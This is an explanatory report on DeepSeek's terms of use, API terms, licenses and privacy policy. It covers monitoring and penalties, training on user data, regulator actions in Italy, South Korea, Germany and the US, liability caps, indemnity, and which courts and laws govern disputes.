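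Developers must also set up user management, monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures to prevent data breaches, misuse and risks of "public opinion". The last phrase makes little sense in English but is familiar from Chinese internet regulation, under which companies are expected to watch for online content that could stir up the public. It is unclear what a developer in the United States would have to do about such risks.

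Suppose a developer sells a homework assistant and a pupil uses it to write threats to a classmate. The developer should already have forbidden this in the product's terms and needs some way to detect it. Otherwise DeepSeek could suspend the developer's account, which would cut off every other pupil too.

DeepSeek has offered developers little help with this task. The December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research center, gave the company no points for guidance on responsible use or for built-in or recommended protections for developers against malicious prompts. In its general API terms, DeepSeek describes its standardized services as a way to "assist" developers with their legal obligations, but it removed that phrase from the April 2026 UK version.

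The UK version is stricter in other respects. Developers must guarantee that their end users will act lawfully and in good faith. If those users don't, the developer is "jointly and severally liable" for any losses DeepSeek suffers, so DeepSeek can demand the full amount from the developer, who then has to try to recover it from the user. Developers must also handle disputes with their own customers, release DeepSeek from those disputes, and tell end users that the Outputs are AI-generated, may contain errors, and are for reference only.

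The longest addition concerns the brand. Developers may not:

- imply a partnership, franchise or other special relationship with DeepSeek
- display its name, logo or model names so prominently that people take it for a co-creator, investor or endorser
- call themselves an "official" or "strategic" partner, a "certified integrator" or anything similar
- associate the brand with illegal, "politically sensitive", vulgar, pornographic, gambling-related or violent content

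A developer who breaks any of these rules commits a "fundamental breach", even if DeepSeek suffers no damage. DeepSeek may then end the contract, keep the unspent balance in the developer's account and demand a public statement that the two have no special relationship. A small firm with £5,000 of prepaid credit could lose all of it by putting "official DSeek partner" on its website.

The penalty may apply more widely than DeepSeek intended. It covers a breach of "any provision of this Section", and the section also requires developers to show their end users a privacy policy. On a literal reading, a developer who forgets to post one could forfeit the same £5,000.

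### Monitoring, penalties and reports to the authorities

In the alpha agreement, DeepSeek reserved the right to review users' behavior, Inputs and Outputs "technically or manually", to filter risky content and to build databases of illegal material. Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images and other media) have required providers to do much the same. Users also had to register under their real names, but now they need only an email address or a third-party account.

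The current Terms of Use mention only "technical means" of reviewing behavior, but DeepSeek has not promised that its employees will never read a conversation.

If a user breaks the rules, DeepSeek can issue a warning, set a deadline for correction, restrict or suspend the account, close it permanently, bar the person from registering again, or delete content. It can also act when the use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone, even if it breaks no specific rule. DeepSeek judges the case itself. Under the API terms, it doesn't have to give prior notice and may publicly announce the penalty. The current Terms of Use no longer contain the alpha agreement's words "without notice", but they don't require notice.

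Users have few ways to challenge a penalty through DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek promises a chance to explain or object only when it restricts an account over inaccurate or suspicious registration details, and it decides whether the explanation is good enough. It promises no such chance to users banned for generating prohibited content.

When DeepSeek suspects illegal activity, it will keep records, report the user to "the competent authorities" and cooperate with their investigation. It doesn't specify which country's authorities. Chinese authorities are the most obvious candidates, because the company is in Hangzhou and the contract is under Chinese law, but the words could cover others. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to restrict or cut off users who break the law, keep records and report them to the authorities. Those measures apply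 to services offered to the public in mainland China, but DeepSeek put a similar clause in its contracts for users abroad.

There is little public evidence of how often DeepSeek does any of this. Stanford CRFM gave it one point for disclosing which uses it prohibits and another for describing how it enforces the rules. The second point relied on the alpha agreement, which was long out of date, though the current terms list similar penalties. DeepSeek received no point for enforcement statistics. A company could earn that point by admitting that it didn't enforce its policy, so the zero shows that DeepSeek didn't disclose this information, not that its enforcement was lax.

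DeepSeek also scored zero for its handling of misuse reports. Its website had a "report a vulnerability" button that led to an email address, but no policy explained what would happen to a report.

Independent safety researchers have particular reason to be cautious. The Terms of Use forbid anyone to "probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities" in the software or network without permission, and Stanford CRFM found no commitment to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The ban clearly covers searching for security holes in DeepSeek's servers. It less clearly covers trying to talk the model into giving dangerous answers, because DeepSeek no longer has a specific rule against evading its filters. But such a test is meant to produce content that the terms prohibit, so a researcher could still lose their account. Someone who downloads R1 and tests it on a private machine doesn't face that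 risk.

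## Data, liability and jurisdiction in DeepSeek's terms

Someone who runs R1 on a private machine sends DeepSeek no data, while users of the app and API send it everything they type. Since 2023, DeepSeek has narrowed its claims on that text and given app users a way to keep it out of training. API customers' position is less clear. Both groups have limited remedies, and the contracts direct disputes to a court in Hangzhou.

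### From a perpetual license to an opt-out switch

Under the alpha test agreement, users gave DeepSeek an irrevocable, perpetual and free license to whatever they uploaded or sent. DeepSeek could edit, publish and translate the material, use it commercially, pass the same rights to others, and sue infringers on its own behalf. Read literally, these terms allowed DeepSeek to take a short story that a user had pasted into the chat window and sell it as a book. DeepSeek also collected and analyzed inputs and outputs to improve the service, and the agreement gave users no way to refuse.

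The API terms of May 2024 contained a similar license, also perpetual and sublicensable, but DeepSeek could use the text only "in connection with the provision of the Services". That limit would have made it hard to justify publishing a customer's short story. Another clause allowed DeepSeek to use Inputs and Outputs to improve its technology after removing anything that could identify a person.

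The March 2026 Terms of Use contain only a version of that second clause. DeepSeek may use Inputs and Outputs "to a minimal extent" to run and improve its services if it encrypts them and irreversibly removes people's identities. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". This setting is apparently on by default, according to BAA Atlas' *Does DeepSeek train on your data?*, a summary of the company's policies.

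Removing identifying details from user data protects personal privacy better than it protects confidential information. If an engineer pastes in the source code of an unreleased product, there may be no names to remove, and DeepSeek could train on the code without breaking its promise. The opt-out therefore matters most to users who submit confidential material like this.

Under a separate rule, DeepSeek may use feedback "without restriction or compensation", and the terms count liking or disliking an answer as feedback. They don't specify whether clicking the dislike button also lets DeepSeek use the conversation in the same way, so a user with confidential material should probably avoid the button.

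It is also unclear what happened to text that people submitted under the old licenses. DeepSeek could argue that a perpetual license survives a change of contract, but a user could reply that, under DeepSeek's terms, each new version replaces the last.

### Whether DeepSeek may train on API data

When DeepSeek rewrote the API terms in January 2025, it removed both the perpetual license and the clause on de-identified data. The new terms neither expressly permit nor prohibit training on customers' data, and they don't mention a switch for opting out. The UK version of April 2026 has the same omissions.

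The general Terms of Use apply wherever the API terms are silent, so they probably govern how DeepSeek may use API data. On this reading, DeepSeek may use de-identified API data just as it uses conversations from the app.

An API customer could reasonably argue that DeepSeek gave up the right to use API data to improve the service. The API terms have their own section on Inputs and Outputs, which repeats most of the corresponding section of the Terms of Use but leaves out the paragraph on improving the service. The 2024 API terms had such a paragraph, and DeepSeek deleted it. Chinese contract law also favors the customer when a standard contract has two reasonable meanings. But in the same revision DeepSeek left its lists of bans to the Terms of Use, so it may simply have been removing duplicates.

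If the general clause applies, the opt-out should apply too. A developer can log in to the chat service with the same account and turn the setting off, but nothing in either contract confirms that this affects text sent through the API. A developer with confidential data should still turn the setting off and ask DeepSeek for written confirmation, or run the downloaded weights instead.

DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover data that people enter into third-party apps built on its API. If a clinic builds an appointment assistant on the API and a patient types in her symptoms, the API terms make the clinic the "controller" of her data, meaning the party that decides why and how to use it. The clinic must publish its own privacy policy, have the patient's consent or another legal basis for using her data, and respond if she asks to have it deleted.

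The API terms call the clinic's arrangement with DeepSeek a "delegation" of processing. European and Chinese data protection laws both restrict a company in DeepSeek's position to the purposes it has agreed with its customer. If DeepSeek used the patient's messages to improve its own models, it would be acting for its own purposes and would need a legal basis. These laws don't cover truly anonymous data, but anonymizing the messages is itself a use of personal data. A European clinic would also need a more detailed processing agreement than the API terms provide.

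### What the privacy policy allows

DeepSeek's privacy policy for people who use the app or website directly is dated 14 February 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025), and the company revised it on 10 February 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). Under both versions, DeepSeek collects account details, whatever users type or upload, messages to customer support, device and network data such as IP addresses, activity logs, location data and, on the website, cookies and payment details.

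| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | Servers in China | China, where DeepSeek "directly" collects, processes and stores the data |
| Data used to improve and train models, as listed for European users | User input, support messages, device and network data, logs | The same, plus account data, location data and cookies |
| Work done by other companies in the group | Storage, security, research, support and similar tasks | The same, plus training foundation models |
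| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | No general warning | Users should not submit it |
| Children | Not aimed at under-14s; parents must agree for those aged 14 to 17 | Not aimed at "children", with no age given |
| Representative in the EU and UK | None named | Prighter Group |

The policy's longer list of training data is hard to reconcile with the Terms of Use, in which DeepSeek promises to make users impossible to identify before it uses their conversations. Account details and location can help identify a person. The two documents are compatible if DeepSeek starts with personal data and removes identifying details before training. The policy also covers "monitoring interactions and usage" under the same heading, and account data may serve that purpose more than training.

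In 2025, users who objected to these uses had to do so by email. The switch came later, by March 2026 at the latest.

DeepSeek keeps account data and user input for as long as the user has an account, and longer if it needs them for legal claims, to deal with violations or for a "legitimate business interest" such as improving the service. Users can delete their chat history in the settings. The policy doesn't guarantee that deleting a conversation removes what a model has already learned from it.

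DeepSeek may also share data with law enforcement, public authorities and copyright holders if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. In principle, it could give a novel's publisher the details of a user who asks the app to reproduce the book.

### What regulators did

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 January 2025. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But the privacy policy it issued two weeks after the order had a section for European users, with the legal bases that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. DeepSeek later appointed Prighter as its representative, which meets another GDPR requirement for companies based outside the EU.

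South Korea's data protection authority also found that DeepSeek had broken privacy rules when it launched its app there, a finding listed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In April 2025, the authority announced that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. One recipient, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and made the app available for download again later that month.

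In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's chat app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Kamp argued that DeepSeek's transfer of German users' data to China was unlawful because the company had not shown that the data would be as well protected there as in the EU.

The word "directly" in the 2026 privacy policy may be a response to this kind of objection. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the GDPR's special rules on transfers apply when a company exports data from Europe, but not when a person in Europe gives data straight to a foreign company. In 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the data might reach China either way, but the new policy mentions only direct collection. Even if DeepSeek is right about this, the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duty to keep data secure.

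In June 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its models can produce made-up information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The March 2026 Terms of Use warn that errors "cannot be entirely avoided" even when the app searches the web, though DeepSeek had included more general warnings since the alpha test.

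In July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their IT systems, and it published the order in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek and warns that prompts could send sensitive data to China.

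### Caps on DeepSeek's liability

A liability cap is the most a company will pay, however large the customer's loss. The table shows the most a developer could recover under each document after contracting for $6,000 of API use in a year and spending all of it.

| Document | DeepSeek's maximum liability | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| API terms, May 2024 | 10% of the contracted amount | $600 |
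| API terms, January 2025, and UK version, April 2026 | Fees consumed in the past twelve months | $6,000 |
| Terms of Use, March 2026 | Fees paid in the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater | $6,000 |

The 2025 revision made the cap ten times higher for this developer. If the developer had paid $6,000 for credit in advance but used only $2,000, the cap would be $2,000, because the API terms prevail and they count fees "consumed" rather than fees "paid". Someone who uses the free app can recover at most $100.

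DeepSeek excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, in all of these contracts. If an outage shuts down a developer's shop for a day, most of the damage is likely to be lost sales, so the developer may recover much less than the cap. The Terms of Use make an exception for losses that a party causes intentionally or through gross negligence. The API terms don't, but Chinese law generally voids clauses that exclude liability for personal injury, or for property damage caused in either of those ways.

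In the UK API terms, DeepSeek also disclaims liability for interruptions and leaks from hacking, power cuts, government orders and other causes beyond its "reasonable control". A hack that exploits a flaw DeepSeek should have fixed is arguably within its control, so this clause wouldn't excuse every breach.

People who download the weights have even less recourse. DeepSeek's own license excludes liability for all damages unless the law requires otherwise, and the MIT License has a similar exclusion. Such exclusions are common for free software, since the developer earns nothing from the download and can't see how people use it.

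### The user's duty to indemnify

The caps limit only DeepSeek's liability. Users of the app and API must indemnify the company, which means covering, with no upper limit, what it has to pay others because of the user's conduct. This duty applies if the user, or anyone else using the account, breaks the terms, or if the user violates the law or someone's rights.

If the developer with the $6,000 contract publishes a defamatory article written with the API, and the victim wins $200,000 from DeepSeek, the developer may have to reimburse DeepSeek for the full amount plus its legal costs. But if a mistake by DeepSeek cost the developer $200,000, the developer could recover no more than $6,000.

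A separate clause requires users who break the rules to compensate DeepSeek for its own losses, including travel expenses, investigation costs and administrative fines. The Terms of Use now reduce the amount owed if DeepSeek was also at fault. The API terms contain no such reduction, although a court might apply one.

The DeepSeek License has a much narrower indemnity. It applies only to distributors who offer their own customers a warranty or accept extra liability, and it covers claims against DeepSeek that result from that offer. Someone who uses V2 privately does not have to indemnify DeepSeek, and the MIT License includes no indemnity.

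### Chinese law and courts in Hangzhou

DeepSeek has chosen Chinese law since its first license and the alpha agreement. The API terms of 2024 and 2025, the UK API terms and the March 2026 Terms of Use all specify the law of mainland China, excluding Hong Kong and Macau. They also name the courts where the Hangzhou company has its registered office.

Under the service contracts, either party "has the right to file a lawsuit" in Hangzhou. The DeepSeek License instead gives the Hangzhou courts "exclusive jurisdiction", so a licensee is not supposed to sue anywhere else. The license also excludes the UN convention on international sales of goods, which might otherwise have replaced parts of Chinese contract law.

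Chinese and EU courts generally presume that a choice of court is exclusive unless the parties agreed otherwise. A user who argues that a right to sue in Hangzhou leaves other courts open would therefore have to persuade the court that the phrase "has the right" shows such an agreement.

The API terms require the parties to try negotiating before they sue, while the current Terms of Use make negotiation optional. The MIT License doesn't specify a governing law or court, so a dispute over R1's weights would fall under the ordinary rules of whichever country's court heard it.

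### How far EU and UK consumer law overrides the contract

Consumers in the EU and UK can probably ignore much of what the terms say about governing law and courts. If a business directs its services at their country, they can sue it in their local courts, even if it is based elsewhere and the contract names another court. The business can usually sue them only there. A choice of foreign law can't remove the mandatory consumer protections of the country where they live.

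DeepSeek would struggle to deny that it directs its services at the UK, since it has drafted contracts specifically for that market. Evidence that it also directs them at the EU includes the European section of its privacy policy and its appointed representative.

These protections also limit the caps. Under EU or UK law, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. In the UK, no contract can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. EU rules on digital services can cover even a free app if the user provides personal data that the company uses for more than providing the service. Training models on conversations would probably count as such a use. A German who uses the free app might have a claim if it doesn't work as promised, even though DeepSeek's terms provide the service "as is".

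DeepSeek's Terms of Use preserve statutory consumer rights that can't be waived, and the liability caps apply only as far as the law permits. The UK version has the same wording. This wording makes the contract easier to defend, but it doesn't specify users' rights. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a choice-of-law clause can be unfair if it gives consumers the impression that only the chosen foreign law applies.

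Most API developers can't rely on these consumer rules, because the law treats someone acting for a trade or profession as a business. A company in Munich that builds a product on the API has most likely accepted Chinese law and the Hangzhou courts, while a student there who uses the API for a hobby is probably a consumer who can sue in Germany.

Data protection law is harder to avoid by contract. People whose data DeepSeek handles in breach of the GDPR can claim compensation in the courts of the EU country where they live, whether they used the app for work or personal purposes.

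A user who wins may still not collect any money. If DeepSeek has no assets in Europe and refuses to pay, the user has to ask a Chinese court to recognize the judgment, which is possible but slow and uncertain. Few people would do that for $100. Complaining to a regulator is free and may achieve more, since the regulator can restrict the app in its country without going to court in Hangzhou.
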